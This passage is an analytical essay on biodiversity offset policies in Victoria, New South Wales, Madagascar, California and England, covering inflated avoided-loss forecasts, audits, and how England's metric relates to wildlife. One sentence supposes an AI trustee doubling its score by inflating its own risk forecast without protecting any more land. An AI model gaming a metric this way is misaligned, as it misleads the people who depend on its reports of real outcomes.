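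They do identify a bias in how Victoria awards credits. Owners earn more for keeping existing vegetation than for growing new vegetation, which gets no prior management gain. The usual justification is that planted sites work less well as ecosystems and may fail. But trees planted on a bare paddock are much more likely to be additional than trees that nobody was going to cut down, and the scoring does not allow for this.

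### What woody cover leaves out

Woody cover is also a proxy, and a cruder one than the habitat score. In the satellite data, a 25-metre square counted as fully wooded if plants taller than two metres shaded more than about 20% of it, so a square could lose half of a dense canopy and still count as fully wooded. The data could not show weeds, wildflowers, seedlings or fallen logs, although the understorey and lack of weeds together make up 40 of the 100 points in a habitat score. The study excluded grassland offsets.

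An owner who spent ten years removing weeds from a fully wooded patch would therefore have produced no measurable gain in this study. The best remaining defence of the avoided-loss offsets is that they may have improved the condition of the vegetation, but zu Ermgassen and colleagues cite research suggesting that this kind of management usually improves condition only slightly. Victoria sold credits based on a predicted rise in the habitat score. Owners must report on their management every year but need not have the site scored again, so nobody can properly check whether the score rose.

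*Evaluation of averted loss gains under Victorian biodiversity offset policy* (2024) reached a similar conclusion by a different method. It examined five trades that the policy permitted in 2019 and 2020, and compared the official gains with gains under plausible forecasts. The official figures for avoided loss were probably between 3 and 240 times too high. If the whole scheme overestimated gains to this extent, up to 86% of the offsets that developers bought would fail to make up for the damage. Five trades are too few to show that it did, but the official figures were probably too high in all five.

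### The government's count and the auditor's

The environment department, now called DEECA, publishes a yearly comparison of losses and gains. Its *Native vegetation removal regulations 2022-2023 Annual no net loss report* (2023) lists approvals to remove 228 hectares of native vegetation and new agreements to protect 940 hectares. The protected area is about four times the area approved for removal, but nearly all of its vegetation was there already. All 20 new agreements covered existing vegetation, and only two included any replanting. If developers use every approval, Victoria will lose 228 hectares of native vegetation and gain only what grows on the replanted ground.

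The department also reports losses and gains in general habitat units, which are habitat hectares adjusted for location. Approved clearing removed 67 units, and the new agreements added 197. This is a fairer comparison because it counts only the predicted gain at the protected sites. But the prediction follows the department's gain-scoring rules, which can award points for prior management and for averting threats that might never have materialised.

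Only 40 of Victoria's 79 councils supplied figures on their permits. DEECA says it is confident that the report includes most approved clearing, but accepts that one year's data cannot show whether the state is achieving no net loss. Developers may wait years before using an approval, and the department cannot measure illegal clearing accurately. In the same year, the public reported 633 suspected cases of illegal clearing covering about 250 hectares, which is more than the total area the authorities had approved.

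The department has better information on whether landholders keep their promises. Its staff visited sites under 79 of the 299 offset agreements it regulates and found 76% compliant, though half of those had minor problems. Weeds were the most common failing. Stricter inspection would not fix the main weakness, which is that many of the promises may have changed very little even where landholders kept them.

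The 2022 audit concluded that Victoria was not meeting its goal of no net loss on private land. It cited the department's estimate that private land loses a net 10,380 habitat hectares a year, from 13,470 of losses and 3,090 of gains. The auditors could not verify this figure because it came from models and assumptions, and there were no measurements to compare it with. The figure also does not measure the offset scheme's shortfall, since it includes clearing that needs no permit and damage by weeds and pests.

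VAGO also found that none of the department's four published reports under its monitoring plan gave the net loss or gain from clearing. The reports gave the number of permits and protected hectares, and the plan called for checking whether officials had followed the guidelines. A department can do well on all of these measures while vegetation declines. The auditors objected that no net loss is a quantitative goal, so the department needs to report the net amount lost or gained.

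The audit also found faulty data and weak enforcement. The department had no habitat maps for 477 threatened species, a quarter of the state's total, so its calculator could require too few offsets from developers where those species live. In five cases, the credit register showed more credits sold than the site had available. None of the four councils in the audit could reliably say how many relevant permits it had issued. Courts had fined illegal clearers considerably less than offset credits would have cost, so a landholder could save money by clearing without a permit.

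### From net gain to no net loss

By the time of the audit, the state had lowered its goal. New rules replaced the Native Vegetation Framework in December 2013, and VAGO says the goal changed from net gain to no net loss in 2014. The goal also became narrower. Under the Framework, the state had promised a recovery across the whole landscape, whereas DEECA now defines no net loss as no reduction in biodiversity value from approved removal. The auditors counted illegal clearing as one reason for the state's failure, but under DEECA's definition Victoria could meet its goal while illegal and exempt clearing continued. A separate state plan, Biodiversity 2037, still aims for a net gain in the extent and condition of habitat.

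The excluded clearing may be much larger than the approved clearing. VNPA (2025), a campaign group for Victoria's national parks, compared the department's annual reports with land-cover data and found that authorities approve between 100 and 500 hectares of clearing a year, while about 10,000 hectares are cleared. The group counted hectares of cleared land, whereas the department's similar figure of 10,380 is an estimated net loss in habitat hectares, which includes declining condition.

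The government has made some changes since the audit. DEECA's *Monitoring, Evaluation and Reporting (MER) Plan* (2023) revised the earlier monitoring plan in response to the auditors' recommendations. In July 2024 the department released a public mapping tool that, according to Bramante and Frith, replaced two outdated systems and produces the loss and gain reports that applicants need. Better records should make it harder to sell the same credit twice, but they will not show whether an owner would have kept the trees anyway. The new tool will also repeat any error in the forecast it uses.

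## New South Wales and Madagascar: credit for clearing that was prevented

Victoria's avoided-loss offsets had no detectable effect on woody cover, because hardly anyone was clearing that kind of woodland. Neighbouring New South Wales relied on the same kind of credit, and Australia's federal rules allowed it for threatened species. A mining company in Madagascar also set out to prevent clearing, and it came much closer to making up for its damage, mainly because farmers really were clearing the forest there.

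### The arithmetic of a prevented loss

The credit for protecting a site depends on three numbers, which Maseyk, Maron and colleagues (2020), in *Improving averted loss estimates for better biodiversity outcomes from offset exchanges*, combine as follows:

gain = area × (risk of loss without protection − risk of loss with protection)

Each risk is the chance that the site will disappear within a fixed period, often twenty years. Suppose a landholder protects 100 hectares of woodland, and the regulator assumes a 20% risk without protection and none with it. The landholder earns 20 hectares of credit, and a developer who buys it can clear 20 hectares. If the true risk without protection was 2%, the protection saved only 2 hectares on average, so 18 of the 20 hectares cleared are an uncompensated loss.

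Protection may also leave some risk, as several forms of legal protection in Australia still permit mining. If a 1% risk remains in the example, the real gain falls from 2 hectares to 1.

The gain also builds up gradually, as the 20% risk of clearing would have over twenty years, but the developer can clear its 20 hectares at once. Protecting 100 hectares produces an immediate gain of 100 hectares only if someone was about to clear them all.

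In *Guidance for deriving ‘Risk of Loss’ estimates when evaluating biodiversity offset proposals*, Maseyk, Evans and Maron (2017) estimated realistic twenty-year risks for Australia by multiplying each local government area's average yearly forest loss from 2005 to 2014 by twenty. For swift parrot habitat in Wagga Wagga, with no sign of a planned development, the estimate was 1.9%. At that risk, a developer relying on protection alone would have to protect about 53 hectares for every hectare cleared. No area lost as much as 1% of its forest a year on average, so even in the area with the highest rate of loss, the ratio would be more than five to one.

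Some sites do face a high risk of clearing. In Banana, in central Queensland, farmers regularly clear young regrowth of brigalow, a kind of acacia. Where all the regrowth is less than twenty years old, the guidance allows an estimated risk of 90 to 100%.

### When the feared clearing would need its own offset

One of the guidance's examples is a site in Coorow, Western Australia, that provides habitat for the endangered Carnaby's black cockatoo. The guidance sets the risk to the site at zero even though somebody has proposed building houses there, because the developer would have to offset the damage.

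Suppose a mine destroys 20 hectares of cockatoo habitat and claims credit for protecting another 20 from a housing development. If the mine had not protected that site, the developer would have cleared it but would have had to produce a 20-hectare gain in habitat elsewhere. Protecting the site prevents the loss but also removes the reason for that gain. The cockatoos end up with no more habitat than if the site had been cleared and offset, so nothing makes up for the 20 hectares under the mine.

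This argument assumes that the housing developer would obey the law and that its offset would work. If offsets usually fail, protecting the site does save some habitat. But a regulator can hardly award credit on the grounds that the scheme's other offsets don't work.

As a result, a government can justify avoided-loss credit only for preventing clearing that the offset rules don't cover. It can justify less of this credit as it regulates more kinds of clearing.

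### Why the forecasts run high

The federal policy adopted in 2012 uses a calculator that requires estimates of the risk of loss with and without protection, but the policy prescribes no method for making them. Maseyk, Evans and Maron reviewed real cases and found that the reasoning behind the estimates varied between projects and states. They warned that without clear guidance, negotiation could influence the figure more than evidence does.

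Everyone in that negotiation has a reason to accept a high estimate of the risk. The higher the estimated risk, the less land the developer has to protect and the more credit a landholder can sell per hectare. Regulators are under pressure to keep offset requirements acceptable to developers, and a pessimistic forecast makes a small requirement look sufficient.

People who care about the wildlife may overestimate the risk too. Maseyk and colleagues point out that fear of losing a threatened species can make its loss seem more likely, as can a recent development nearby. Protecting any particular wood looks like a good thing, so an assessor may see no harm in a high estimate of the risk. The researchers add that landholders could create a threat on paper, for instance by getting permission for a development they never intend to build.

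An AI trustee that made its own forecasts could double its score by doubling the assumed risk, without protecting another tree.

Australian offset policies assumed pessimistic rates of decline. In *Locking in loss*, Maron, Bull and colleagues (2015) calculated the rates implied by offset rules across the country and found that, on average, they were more than five times steeper than recent rates of vegetation loss. The steepest was 4.2% a year, at which a wood would lose more than half its value in twenty years.

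The rules may also have allowed for declining condition, which maps of clearing do not show. According to Maron and her co-authors, condition would have to be falling rapidly to explain the gap, but the policies that separated condition from area did not assume a rapid fall.

An inflated forecast can also cause the decline it predicts, as David Pannell warned. Suppose a regulator assumes that a district will lose 20% of its 125 hectares of woodland, and a developer clears 25 hectares. The regulator counts this as a loss of only 20 hectares, because it assumes that a fifth of the cleared land would have lost its woodland anyway. Protecting the remaining 100 hectares earns 20 hectares of credit, which offsets the counted loss. The woodland has then shrunk from 125 hectares to 100, exactly the 20% forecast. If the true risk was 2%, about 122 hectares would have survived without the clearing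 or the offset.

Pannell Discussions explains that South Australia tries to avoid the problem by requiring gains 10% larger than the damage. In the example, that would mean protecting 110 hectares instead of 100, but given the true risk, more than 1,200 are needed.

### A balance due in 146 years

In New South Wales, a native vegetation policy introduced in 2005 was supposed to prevent broad-scale clearing unless it improved or maintained environmental values. In *Outcomes from 10 years of biodiversity offsetting*, Gibbons, Macintosh and colleagues (2018) found that over ten years officials approved clearing 21,928 hectares of native vegetation in return for offsets covering 83,459 hectares. They estimated that it would take 146 years to reach no net loss in the area of native vegetation.

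In New South Wales, 82% of the offset area earned its credit by preventing the loss of existing vegetation. *Lessons from 10 years of biodiversity offsetting in New South Wales* (Gibbons 2017), a slide presentation on the research, reports that the policy assumed this vegetation would otherwise disappear at 0.50% a year, but the actual rate was 0.13%. At the actual rate, protecting these roughly 68,000 hectares prevents only about 90 hectares of clearing a year. At the assumed rate, it would still have prevented only about 340 hectares a year, so the policy's designers had accepted a long wait for the credited gains even if their forecast was right.

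Zu Ermgassen and colleagues call this the most robust earlier evaluation of a government-run vegetation offset policy, but they note that it used the region's long-term deforestation rate and did not match each offset with similar land. This may have made the policy look more effective than it was. Gibbons's slides report that offsets tended to be on steeper, less fertile land than the developments. Farmers have less reason to clear such land, so the true risk of clearing there may have been below 0.13%.

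The policy's measure of quality was also a problem. Officials predicted net gains in 10 of the 14 habitat attributes they assessed, and the combined score showed an overall gain. But the trades replaced features that are hard to restore, such as mature trees, with ones that are easy to restore, such as seedlings. Gibbons recommends counting and trading the attributes separately, because combining them into one weighted score makes such swaps easier.

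Developers also tended to clear vegetation in fragmented landscapes and protect it in more intact ones. This can harm birds even if the two sites have the same score, because losing a wood matters more where few are left.

Gibbons and colleagues found no significant change in the long-term rate of deforestation after the policy began, although having to pay for offsets should in theory discourage clearing. They also could not tell whether developers had met the conditions they had agreed to, because the state had no record of it.

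New South Wales has since adopted a newer scheme, which predicts gains over twenty years. Gordon, Curtsdotter and colleagues (2025), in *Five years of offsetting native vegetation*, examined 1,395 assessments from 2017 to 2023. Developers offset each cleared hectare with an average of 4.9 hectares, and the offset sites tended to be larger and in better condition than the cleared sites. Active restoration, such as planting, covered less than 20% of the offset area and supplied 7% of the credits. Most of the predicted gain came from managing threats to existing vegetation.

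The data were too limited to judge individual trades, but the researchers concluded that the scheme as a whole was unlikely to achieve no net loss. Part of the problem is the delay before offsets mature, which would remain even if every prediction were right. If developers clear 100 hectares a year and each offset matures evenly over twenty years, the state ends up about 1,000 hectares short and stays there as long as the clearing continues.

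### Conflicts of interest and new rules

The state's Auditor-General examined the newer scheme in 2022. *Damning Auditor-General's report finds Coalition's biodiversity conservation architecture is a house of cards*, a summary by the campaign group Nature Conservation Council, lists problems with integrity, transparency and conflicts of interest. One conflict involved the Biodiversity Conservation Trust, a government body that was at once a supplier, an intermediary and a participant in the market. Developers can pay the Trust to take over their offset obligations, which gives it a reason to want cheap credits, while it also manages the agreements that create them. The audit also found no plan to fund offset sites in the long term and no monitoring that could show whether they were producing the promised gains.

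A committee of the state's upper house investigated the scheme's integrity and published its findings later that year. Journalists had reported that consultants who advised on government projects also had interests in land that supplied offsets for them. A consultant in that position can profit from a high estimate of either the project's damage or the offset's gain.

The state parliament amended the scheme in November 2024. Developers must now take genuine steps to avoid and minimise harm before using offsets, and the government can restrict payments into the Trust's fund. The law also requires a strategy for moving from no net loss to a net positive outcome. These changes could reduce clearing, but a more ambitious goal does not correct an inflated forecast of what would have happened without the offset.

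The federal government has been rewriting its rules as well. *Offsetting our way to extinction* (2022), a report by the Environmental Defenders Office, a legal centre, argued that governments had weakened offset rules to make development easier. The federal government's *Draft Offset Standard policy paper* acknowledges that the old law gave the minister no explicit power to make an approval conditional on an offset, which left much to discretion.

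Parliament passed reforms in November 2025, leaving the details to regulations and an offset standard. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *Draft Offset Standard introduces net gain requirement for EPBC Act approvals*, the draft standard would require a measurable net gain for the affected species or habitat. Developers would have to secure an offset before doing the damage but could deliver it in stages.

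In a guide for people commenting on the draft, EDO (2026) objected that the law did not clearly define net gain, and called for regulations tying it to the government's policy and calculator. The definition matters because a net gain measured against a forecast of steep decline can still be an absolute loss. EDO (2026) noted in a submission on the Nature Repair Market, a related federal scheme, that neither the standard nor the updated calculator was final in May 2026. The following month, Conservation Council ACT Region (2026) was still asking for the standard to require formal legal protection for offset sites under repair.

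England's policymakers chose a fixed baseline after studying Australia's failures, and an accounting system developed for New Zealand's Department of Conservation uses one too. But a fixed baseline gives no credit for protection, even where the threat is real.

### The forest around the Ambatovy mine

The Ambatovy nickel and cobalt mine in eastern Madagascar destroyed or badly degraded 2,064 hectares of natural rainforest. Forest nearby was under real threat from small-scale farmers, who were clearing it to grow crops. To offset the mine's damage, the mining company set out to slow that clearing at four sites covering 28,740 hectares. It and its partner organisations set up community associations to manage the forest, helped them enforce restrictions, and promoted other ways of earning a living.

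In *On track to achieve no net loss of forest at Madagascar's biggest mine*, Devenish, Desbureaux and colleagues (2022) tested whether the mine's offsets had prevented clearing. They divided satellite maps into squares 30 metres wide and matched squares inside the offsets with squares elsewhere in the region that faced similar pressures. They then compared how deforestation changed in each group once protection began. They left land within ten kilometres of the offsets out of this comparison, in case farmers had moved there, and checked it separately. They found no significant increase in clearing on that land.

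Across the four sites, protection cut annual deforestation by an estimated 58%. By January 2020 it had saved about 1,644 hectares of forest, or 79% of what the mine destroyed, though the uncertainty is wide, from 674 to 3,122 hectares. The researchers projected that the offsets would make up for the whole loss by the end of 2021 if the recent pace continued, with a possible range of 2018 to 2033.

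Such results can depend on arbitrary choices in the matching, so the researchers repeated the analysis in 116 other ways. The overall reduction remained statistically significant in 106 of them, and none showed a significant increase in deforestation.

The contrast with New South Wales comes mainly from the area protected per hectare cleared and the rate of clearing that the protection prevented.

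| | New South Wales, 2005 policy | Ambatovy |
|---|---|---|
| Vegetation cleared or approved for clearing | 21,928 ha | 2,064 ha |
| Area of offsets | 83,459 ha | 28,740 ha |
| Offset hectares per hectare cleared | 3.8 | 13.9 |
| Clearing prevented each year, as a share of the protected area | About 0.13% | About 0.9% |
| Estimated time to no net loss of area | 146 years | About 12 years from the first offset |

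Ambatovy protected nearly four times as much land for each hectare it cleared, and each protected hectare prevented about seven times as much clearing. The company's accounting was also cautious. It counted its own damage in full, even where the forest might have disappeared anyway, and assumed less background deforestation than the researchers later estimated.

That estimate may still be too high. The mine employs about 9,000 people, many of whom moved to the area, and they probably increased the demand for food, charcoal and firewood. If this led to more clearing in the comparison forest, the calculation gives the company credit for preventing clearing that its own mine made more likely. Neither the company nor the researchers could measure this effect.

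Nearly all of the measurable benefit came from one of the four sites, Ankerana, where deforestation fell by 96%. Another site showed no detectable effect, and the researchers could not evaluate a third on its own because deforestation there was already following a different trend from that on the comparison land.

Forest cover is only a proxy for the company's goal of no net loss of biodiversity. The maps do not show selective logging or hunting, and the researchers had no data on how individual species fared. Many species in Madagascar live in very small areas, so a mine could drive one to extinction even if the offsets prevented as much forest loss as the mine caused. The company tried to reduce this risk by surveying the mine site before clearing it and moving priority species elsewhere. It also chose Ankerana partly because it was thought to contain the same rare type of forest as the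 mine site.

Much of the burden fell on families near the offsets, who had used the forest for farmland, food, fuel and building materials. Research in four communities found that people did not think the company's help made up for what they had lost. The help failed to reach those whom the restrictions hurt most, and people lost access to the forest long before they could benefit from the new sources of income. The strict enforcement that caused this hardship may also explain why Ankerana did so well.

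The gain might not last, either. The company expects to leave between 2040 and 2050, and Madagascar has chronically underfunded its protected areas. If farmers then clear the forest in the offsets, the company will only have delayed its loss, while the original forest at the mine may never recover.

Even if the offsets succeed, the region will have less forest than before the mine opened. Maron and colleagues point out that the offsets could balance the damage only because so much forest was already disappearing. Zu Ermgassen and colleagues caution against generalising from Ambatovy to government-run markets. Ambatovy was a single, well-funded project with its own method of calculation, carried out partly to satisfy international lenders, whereas markets apply simplified scores to many different habitats.

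### Californian banks that may have held back recovery

An avoided-loss offset can also prevent a gain. California's species conservation banks earn credits mostly by protecting existing habitat, and sell them to developers whose projects harm threatened species. *Quantifying habitat losses and gains made by U.S. Species Conservation Banks* (Sonter and colleagues, 2019) compared 59 banks, covering 15,350 hectares, with similar land elsewhere in the state.

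Between 2001 and 2011 the banks prevented the loss of about 62 hectares of natural vegetation, excluding clearing for urban development. Including that clearing raises the total to 788 hectares, so most of the apparent benefit comes from counting losses that others would have had to compensate for.

Natural vegetation returned to farmed and developed land much more often outside the banks than inside them. The researchers estimated that the banks had prevented about 1,424 hectares of recovery, far more than the area of vegetation loss they prevented. One possible reason is that land in a bank does not qualify for other restoration programmes. If those programmes have fixed budgets, they may have restored other land instead, and the state as a whole would have lost less recovery than the figure suggests.

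Some banks may also have chosen not to restore natural vegetation. Swainson's hawks and giant garter snakes can benefit from farmland, so a bank set up for them might have good reason to keep its fields. Natural vegetation is a poor proxy for the success of such a bank, and counting the animals would be a better test.

Verner-Crist (2026), in *Inconsistencies and Underperformance in US Biodiversity Offsets Policy*, used thirty years of monitoring records from 36 Californian sites to check whether offset banks supported four species they were meant to protect. The banks consistently provided occupied habitat for two of the species. For the other two, most banks recorded few or no animals despite many surveys. Overall, 23% of banks never recorded the species they were meant to protect, and 56% could not show that it had bred successfully. Patchy monitoring may have missed some animals, but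 most banks can sell credits for a species without having to show that it lives there.

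## England: what the biodiversity metric rewards

England measures gains from a fixed starting point, so it doesn't rely on the forecasts of land clearing that inflated credits in Victoria and New South Wales. This makes the score more important, because landowners choose which habitats to create partly based on how much each will earn.

The Environment Act 2021 requires most new developments to achieve at least a 10% gain in biodiversity units and to maintain the new habitat for 30 years. The policy, biodiversity net gain (BNG), took effect for larger projects in February 2024 and for small ones that April. Nationally significant infrastructure was due to follow on 2 November 2026, after earlier postponements, according to government guidance updated that June. Developers should first create or improve habitat on their own site, then buy units from landowners elsewhere, and buy government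 credits only as a last resort. Places including Sweden and Singapore have modelled their metrics on England's, so any bias in the English metric could spread.

### The formula

For a habitat that already exists, the calculation is:

units = area × distinctiveness × condition × strategic significance

The scores come from *The Statutory Biodiversity Metric User Guide* (2024), published by Defra, the environment department. Area is in hectares. Distinctiveness depends on the type of habitat, including its rarity and the species it supports. It is 0 for paved ground, 2 for low, 4 for medium, 6 for high and 8 for very high. Condition is 1 for poor, 2 for moderate and 3 for good, with half-points in between. Strategic significance is 1.15 if the habitat matches the local nature recovery strategy, the area's official plan for conservation priorities, and usually 1 otherwise.

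A habitat that someone promises to create gets three discounts as well:

units = area × distinctiveness × condition × strategic significance × time × difficulty × distance

The time factor takes off 3.5%, compounded, for each year the habitat needs to reach its target condition, so it is 0.84 for five years and 0.59 for fifteen. The difficulty factor is 1 for habitats that are easy to create, 0.67 or 0.33 for harder ones and 0.1 for the hardest. The distance factor is 1 if the new habitat is in the same planning area or natural landscape area as the damage, 0.75 in a neighbouring one and 0.5 farther away. When a landowner improves an existing habitat, the time and difficulty discounts apply only to the units added.

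Trading rules limit which units can replace which. A developer who destroys a high-distinctiveness habitat must replace it with the same type. A developer who destroys a medium-distinctiveness habitat can replace it with another medium habitat of the same broad kind, such as woodland, or with anything of higher distinctiveness. Hedgerows and watercourses have separate accounts. The trading rules apply only until the developer reaches no net loss, and the extra 10% can come from any habitat in the same account.

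The 15% location bonus is larger than the 10% gain the law requires. Suppose a developer destroys 10 units in an area with a published strategy, where existing habitat never gets the bonus, and so owes 11. New habitat that matches the strategy needs to be worth only 9.57 units before the bonus, because 9.57 × 1.15 ≈ 11. A well-placed habitat may be worth more to wildlife, but the developer can report a 10% gain even though the new habitat is worth slightly less before the bonus than the habitat destroyed.

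### One hectare of wheat

Suppose a farmer wants to sell units from a hectare of wheat. Wheat has a distinctiveness of 2 and a fixed condition score of 1, so the hectare starts with 2 units. The farmer can sell only the units that a new habitat adds. The table compares four options, each in moderate condition with no location bonus or distance discount. The grassland figures come from *Ecological implications of nature offset markets in England* (2025), a briefing by the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences. The woodland multipliers are those listed in *Can we trust BNG for woodland?* (Stuart, Gall and colleagues, 2025), a University of Oxford report for the Woodland Trust, a conservation charity.

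| New habitat | Distinctiveness × condition | Time | Difficulty | Units | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral grassland | 4 × 2 | 0.84 (5 years) | 1 | 6.69 | +4.69 |
| Ordinary broadleaved woodland | 4 × 2 | 0.59 (15 years) | 1 | 4.69 | +2.69 |
| Calcareous grassland, on chalk or limestone | 6 × 2 | 0.70 (10 years) | 0.33 | 2.77 | +0.77 |
| Lowland mixed deciduous woodland | 6 × 2 | 0.32 (over 30 years) | 0.33 | 1.27 | −0.73 |

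Neutral grassland, a broad category that covers many ordinary meadows, has the same distinctiveness, condition and difficulty as ordinary woodland, and scores higher only because it matures ten years sooner. Lowland mixed deciduous woodland, a national conservation priority, would be worth 12 units if it existed today. The time discount reduces that to 3.84, and the difficulty discount then reduces it to 1.27, which is less than the wheat was worth.

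In practice the last option is even less attractive. New woodland of this type can rarely reach moderate condition, which requires at least one veteran tree per hectare. Defra's rules also make the landowner enter the new wood as ordinary woodland unless it replaces a destroyed high-distinctiveness wood.

The discounts make sense because a developer destroys habitat now, while the replacement takes years to grow and may fail. But the formula scores the new habitat once, at its target condition, and adds nothing for how long it lasts or how much it might improve after that. For example, it heavily discounts a wood that takes 40 years to mature, even if the wood then stands for centuries.

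### Which habitats gain units

Miles and colleagues ran this calculation for almost every grassland, scrub, woodland and wetland that someone could create within 30 years. They started from cropland and from modified grassland in poor condition, which is usually species-poor farm pasture. These two habitats made up 53% of the land before development in a sample of projects from six councils that adopted the policy early. Each starting habitat had 131 possible outcomes, counting up to three levels of condition for each habitat created.

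Of the 131 outcomes, 54 lost units when the starting habitat was cropland, and 45 did when it was modified grassland. About nine in ten of these losses would have been gains without the time and difficulty discounts. New grassland and scrub gained units more often than new woodland and wetland, and habitats of high or very high distinctiveness were under-represented among the gains.

Whether this conflicts with national policy depends on the policy. The government has a legally binding target to create or restore 500,000 hectares of wildlife-rich habitat by 2042. Outcomes that could count towards this target were slightly more common among the gains from cropland than among the losses, partly because the target accepts good neutral grassland, so the bias towards easy habitats would hardly show in progress towards it.

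Landowners can reduce the time discount by creating the habitat before they sell the units. Starting five years early turned just over half of the losing outcomes from cropland into gains, but grassland and scrub still came out ahead. Starting early also means paying for the work years before any income arrives. The location bonus doesn't help much either, since it would raise the deciduous woodland in the table only from 1.27 units to 1.46.

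The main gap in this analysis is that Miles and colleagues had no public data on prices or costs, and landowners care more about profit than about units. Before costs, a hectare of ordinary new woodland would earn as much as a hectare of neutral grassland if woodland units sold for about 1.7 times the price of grassland units. Some woodland units may well sell at that price. But landowners' offers so far fit the prediction, as almost half the habitat area promised in the early off-site market was neutral grassland.

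### The same discount protects old woods

Miles and colleagues also give the best argument for the discounts: they make rare habitats expensive to destroy. The metric counts a destroyed habitat at its full score but discounts the score of its replacement. Destroying a hectare of deciduous woodland in moderate condition counts as a loss of 12 units, while planting a hectare to replace it earns little more than one. Stuart and colleagues calculate that the developer would have to plant almost ten hectares. Woodland units cost between £30,500 and £57,125 each in October 2024, so buying 12 would cost roughly £370,000 to £690,000.

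Developers can see this early enough to change their plans. The official guidance, *Calculate biodiversity value with the statutory biodiversity metric*, gives the example of a site where building on woodland would mean providing 22 units and building on modified grassland only 8.8. In the early-adopting councils, developers mostly cleared cropland and degraded pasture. This is only weak evidence that the unit requirement influences where developers build, because farmland already made up most of the undeveloped land that went to new housing between 2013 and 2022, before the policy was compulsory, according to the Royal Society.

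It is hard to keep the deterrent and remove the bias, because the units that reward a seller also count as the compensation a buyer must provide. If Defra doubled the units for a hectare of new deciduous woodland, more landowners might plant it, but a developer who felled an old wood would have to plant only half as much. A public subsidy for planting would raise the reward without reducing the compensation, and Miles and colleagues suggest subsidies of this sort.

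They also suggest relaxing the difficulty discount where a site suits the habitat, such as calcareous grassland on chalky soil. The discount is now the same for every site in the country. Defra does allow planning authorities to depart from the usual rules in exceptional ecological circumstances, but Stuart and colleagues found no record of anyone using this exception.

### Woodland on the register

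Stuart and colleagues examined what landowners were offering in the first 84 habitat banks on England's official register, from February 2024 to June 2025. The banks planned 2,819 hectares of habitat, of which 380 hectares, or 13%, were woodland or individual trees. Most of that was improvement to existing woods. None of the banks offered upland oakwood, native pine or lowland beech and yew woodland.

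Developers also bought few woodland units. The register showed 12 sales of woodland or trees, covering 3.18 hectares in total. Development destroyed an average of 355 hectares of woodland a year between 2017 and 2022, but the two figures are not directly comparable because developers provide most of their compensation on their own sites. Sales may also be low partly because the charge deters developers from clearing woods. If it does, few of them need woodland units, and they can use cheap grassland for the extra 10%.

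A developer who destroys a wood can compensate by improving another. To make up for one hectare of deciduous woodland in moderate condition, the developer could improve almost nine hectares of ordinary woodland in poor condition, provided the work could bring them to good condition in time. The units would balance, but England would have one hectare less woodland. American wetland banks produced the same kind of shortfall when they earned credits by improving existing marshes. Defra acknowledges the problem in its manual and tells developers to consider creating woodland as well.

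The metric deals better with landowners who try to lower a site's score before the survey, for example by felling a wood or ploughing a meadow. Under Defra's rules, the assessor must record a felled wood as a high-distinctiveness habitat in good condition, which scores 18 units per hectare. If the wood was only in moderate condition, felling it first therefore increases the number of units that must be replaced. The rule only works if somebody finds out that the wood was there.

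### A net gain on less land

The metric lets a small area of better habitat replace a large area of worse habitat. A ten-hectare wheat field is worth 20 units, so a builder who develops it needs 22 units afterwards to report a net gain of 10%. Neutral grassland in moderate condition provides 6.69 units per hectare, so 3.3 hectares of it are enough, and the builder can cover the other 6.7 hectares with houses and roads.

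The Royal Society cites an analysis of early-adopting councils in which the area of non-urban green space fell by 34%. A 2010 review for the government called for England's habitats to be bigger, better and more joined up. The Society uses that standard in its briefing and concludes that the policy does not lead to bigger patches of habitat, may not lead to better ones, and gives developers no incentive to connect them. A meadow that links two others scores no more than the same meadow surrounded by car parks, unless the local strategy favours its location. An earlier version of the metric included a multiplier for connectivity, but its designers dropped it because users found it too hard to apply.

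The preference for building new habitat on the development site makes this worse. In its briefing, the Royal Society warns that such habitat is likely to suffer from dog fouling and other disturbance, and the formula doesn't discount for that. But on-site habitat keeps some nature near the people who lost it. The Royal Society asks for a balance between the two, and checks on whether replacement habitats turn out smaller, less varied or in worse condition than the ones developers destroyed.

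The exchange for the wheat field could still be good if a hectare of meadow really supports as much wildlife as three hectares of wheat.

### Do more units mean more wildlife?

*England's statutory biodiversity metric enhances plant, but not bird nor butterfly, biodiversity* (Marshall, Wade and colleagues, 2024) compared the metric's scores with long-running wildlife records from 24 English sites. One of the researchers, Jo Treweek, helped devise the framework that Defra based the metric on.

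For plants, they found a small link. Across about 1,000 survey plots, each additional unit per hectare was associated with about 1% more plant species. Scores ranged from 2 to 24, so by this estimate the highest-scoring plots have only about a quarter more species than the lowest-scoring ones, despite scoring twelve times as high. Plants in higher-scoring plots also tended to be rarer and to have declined more. This is partly built into the metric, because a habitat's distinctiveness depends on its rarity.

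For birds and butterflies, Marshall and colleagues tested ten measures, including the number of species and the number of individuals, and found no link between any of them and the metric. This result is less certain because only 8 sites had bird records and 13 had butterfly records, and most of the sites were nature reserves or similarly protected land, which developers seldom build on. They thought more sites might reveal a link for birds.

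Animals that move less should be a fairer test, because they depend more on the particular field where surveyors find them. Duffus, Atkins and colleagues (2025), in *A globally influential area-condition metric is a poor proxy for invertebrate biodiversity*, trapped beetles, spiders, woodlice and other ground-dwelling invertebrates on 14 parcels of land in 2022 and 22 others in 2023, nearly all of them grassland. They identified many of the species from DNA. They found no reliable link between a parcel's score per hectare and the number of animals or species there. Some low-scoring grasslands had more of both than grasslands in the top category.

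Duffus and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was too small to detect a weak link, but they argue that people apply the metric one site at a time, so the link should be visible even among a few sites. That standard is fair for a trading system, because a developer swaps one particular field for another, and a link that appears only on average over thousands of fields would leave many of those swaps badly wrong.

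Part of the mismatch comes from how assessors judge condition. A grassland loses marks if bare ground, scattered scrub or certain unwanted plants cover more than 5% of it. Many insects need bare ground and scrub, and the unwanted plants include thistles and nettles, which feed pollinators. Marshall and colleagues trace some of these criteria to a scheme for assessing farmland, where thistles are a nuisance because they reduce grazing. A manager can raise the score by getting rid of the bare ground, scrub and unwanted plants, which may leave the field with fewer insects. This is causal Goodhart, and it can be worse than trucking logs into a plantation, which was useless but did no harm.

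Cropland has the opposite problem, because its condition score is fixed however farmers manage it. In Marshall's study, the only plots with more than one nationally threatened plant species were in an experimental wheat field at Rothamsted, where nobody has used herbicide since 1968. Shepherd's needle and corn buttercup grow there. The metric gives that field 2 units per hectare, the same as any other wheat field.

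Defra calls units a proxy in its manual and does not claim that they measure species. The manual also says that units are no substitute for expert advice, and it leaves existing legal protection for wildlife in place. The Royal Society considers habitat a sound basis for the policy because protecting habitat can work better than targeting individual species. Both points are reasonable, but the 10% gain that the law requires is still measured in units. Neither field study followed a site while its score rose, so they cannot show whether creating units brings more wildlife to a site over time.

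### Two ecologists in one meadow

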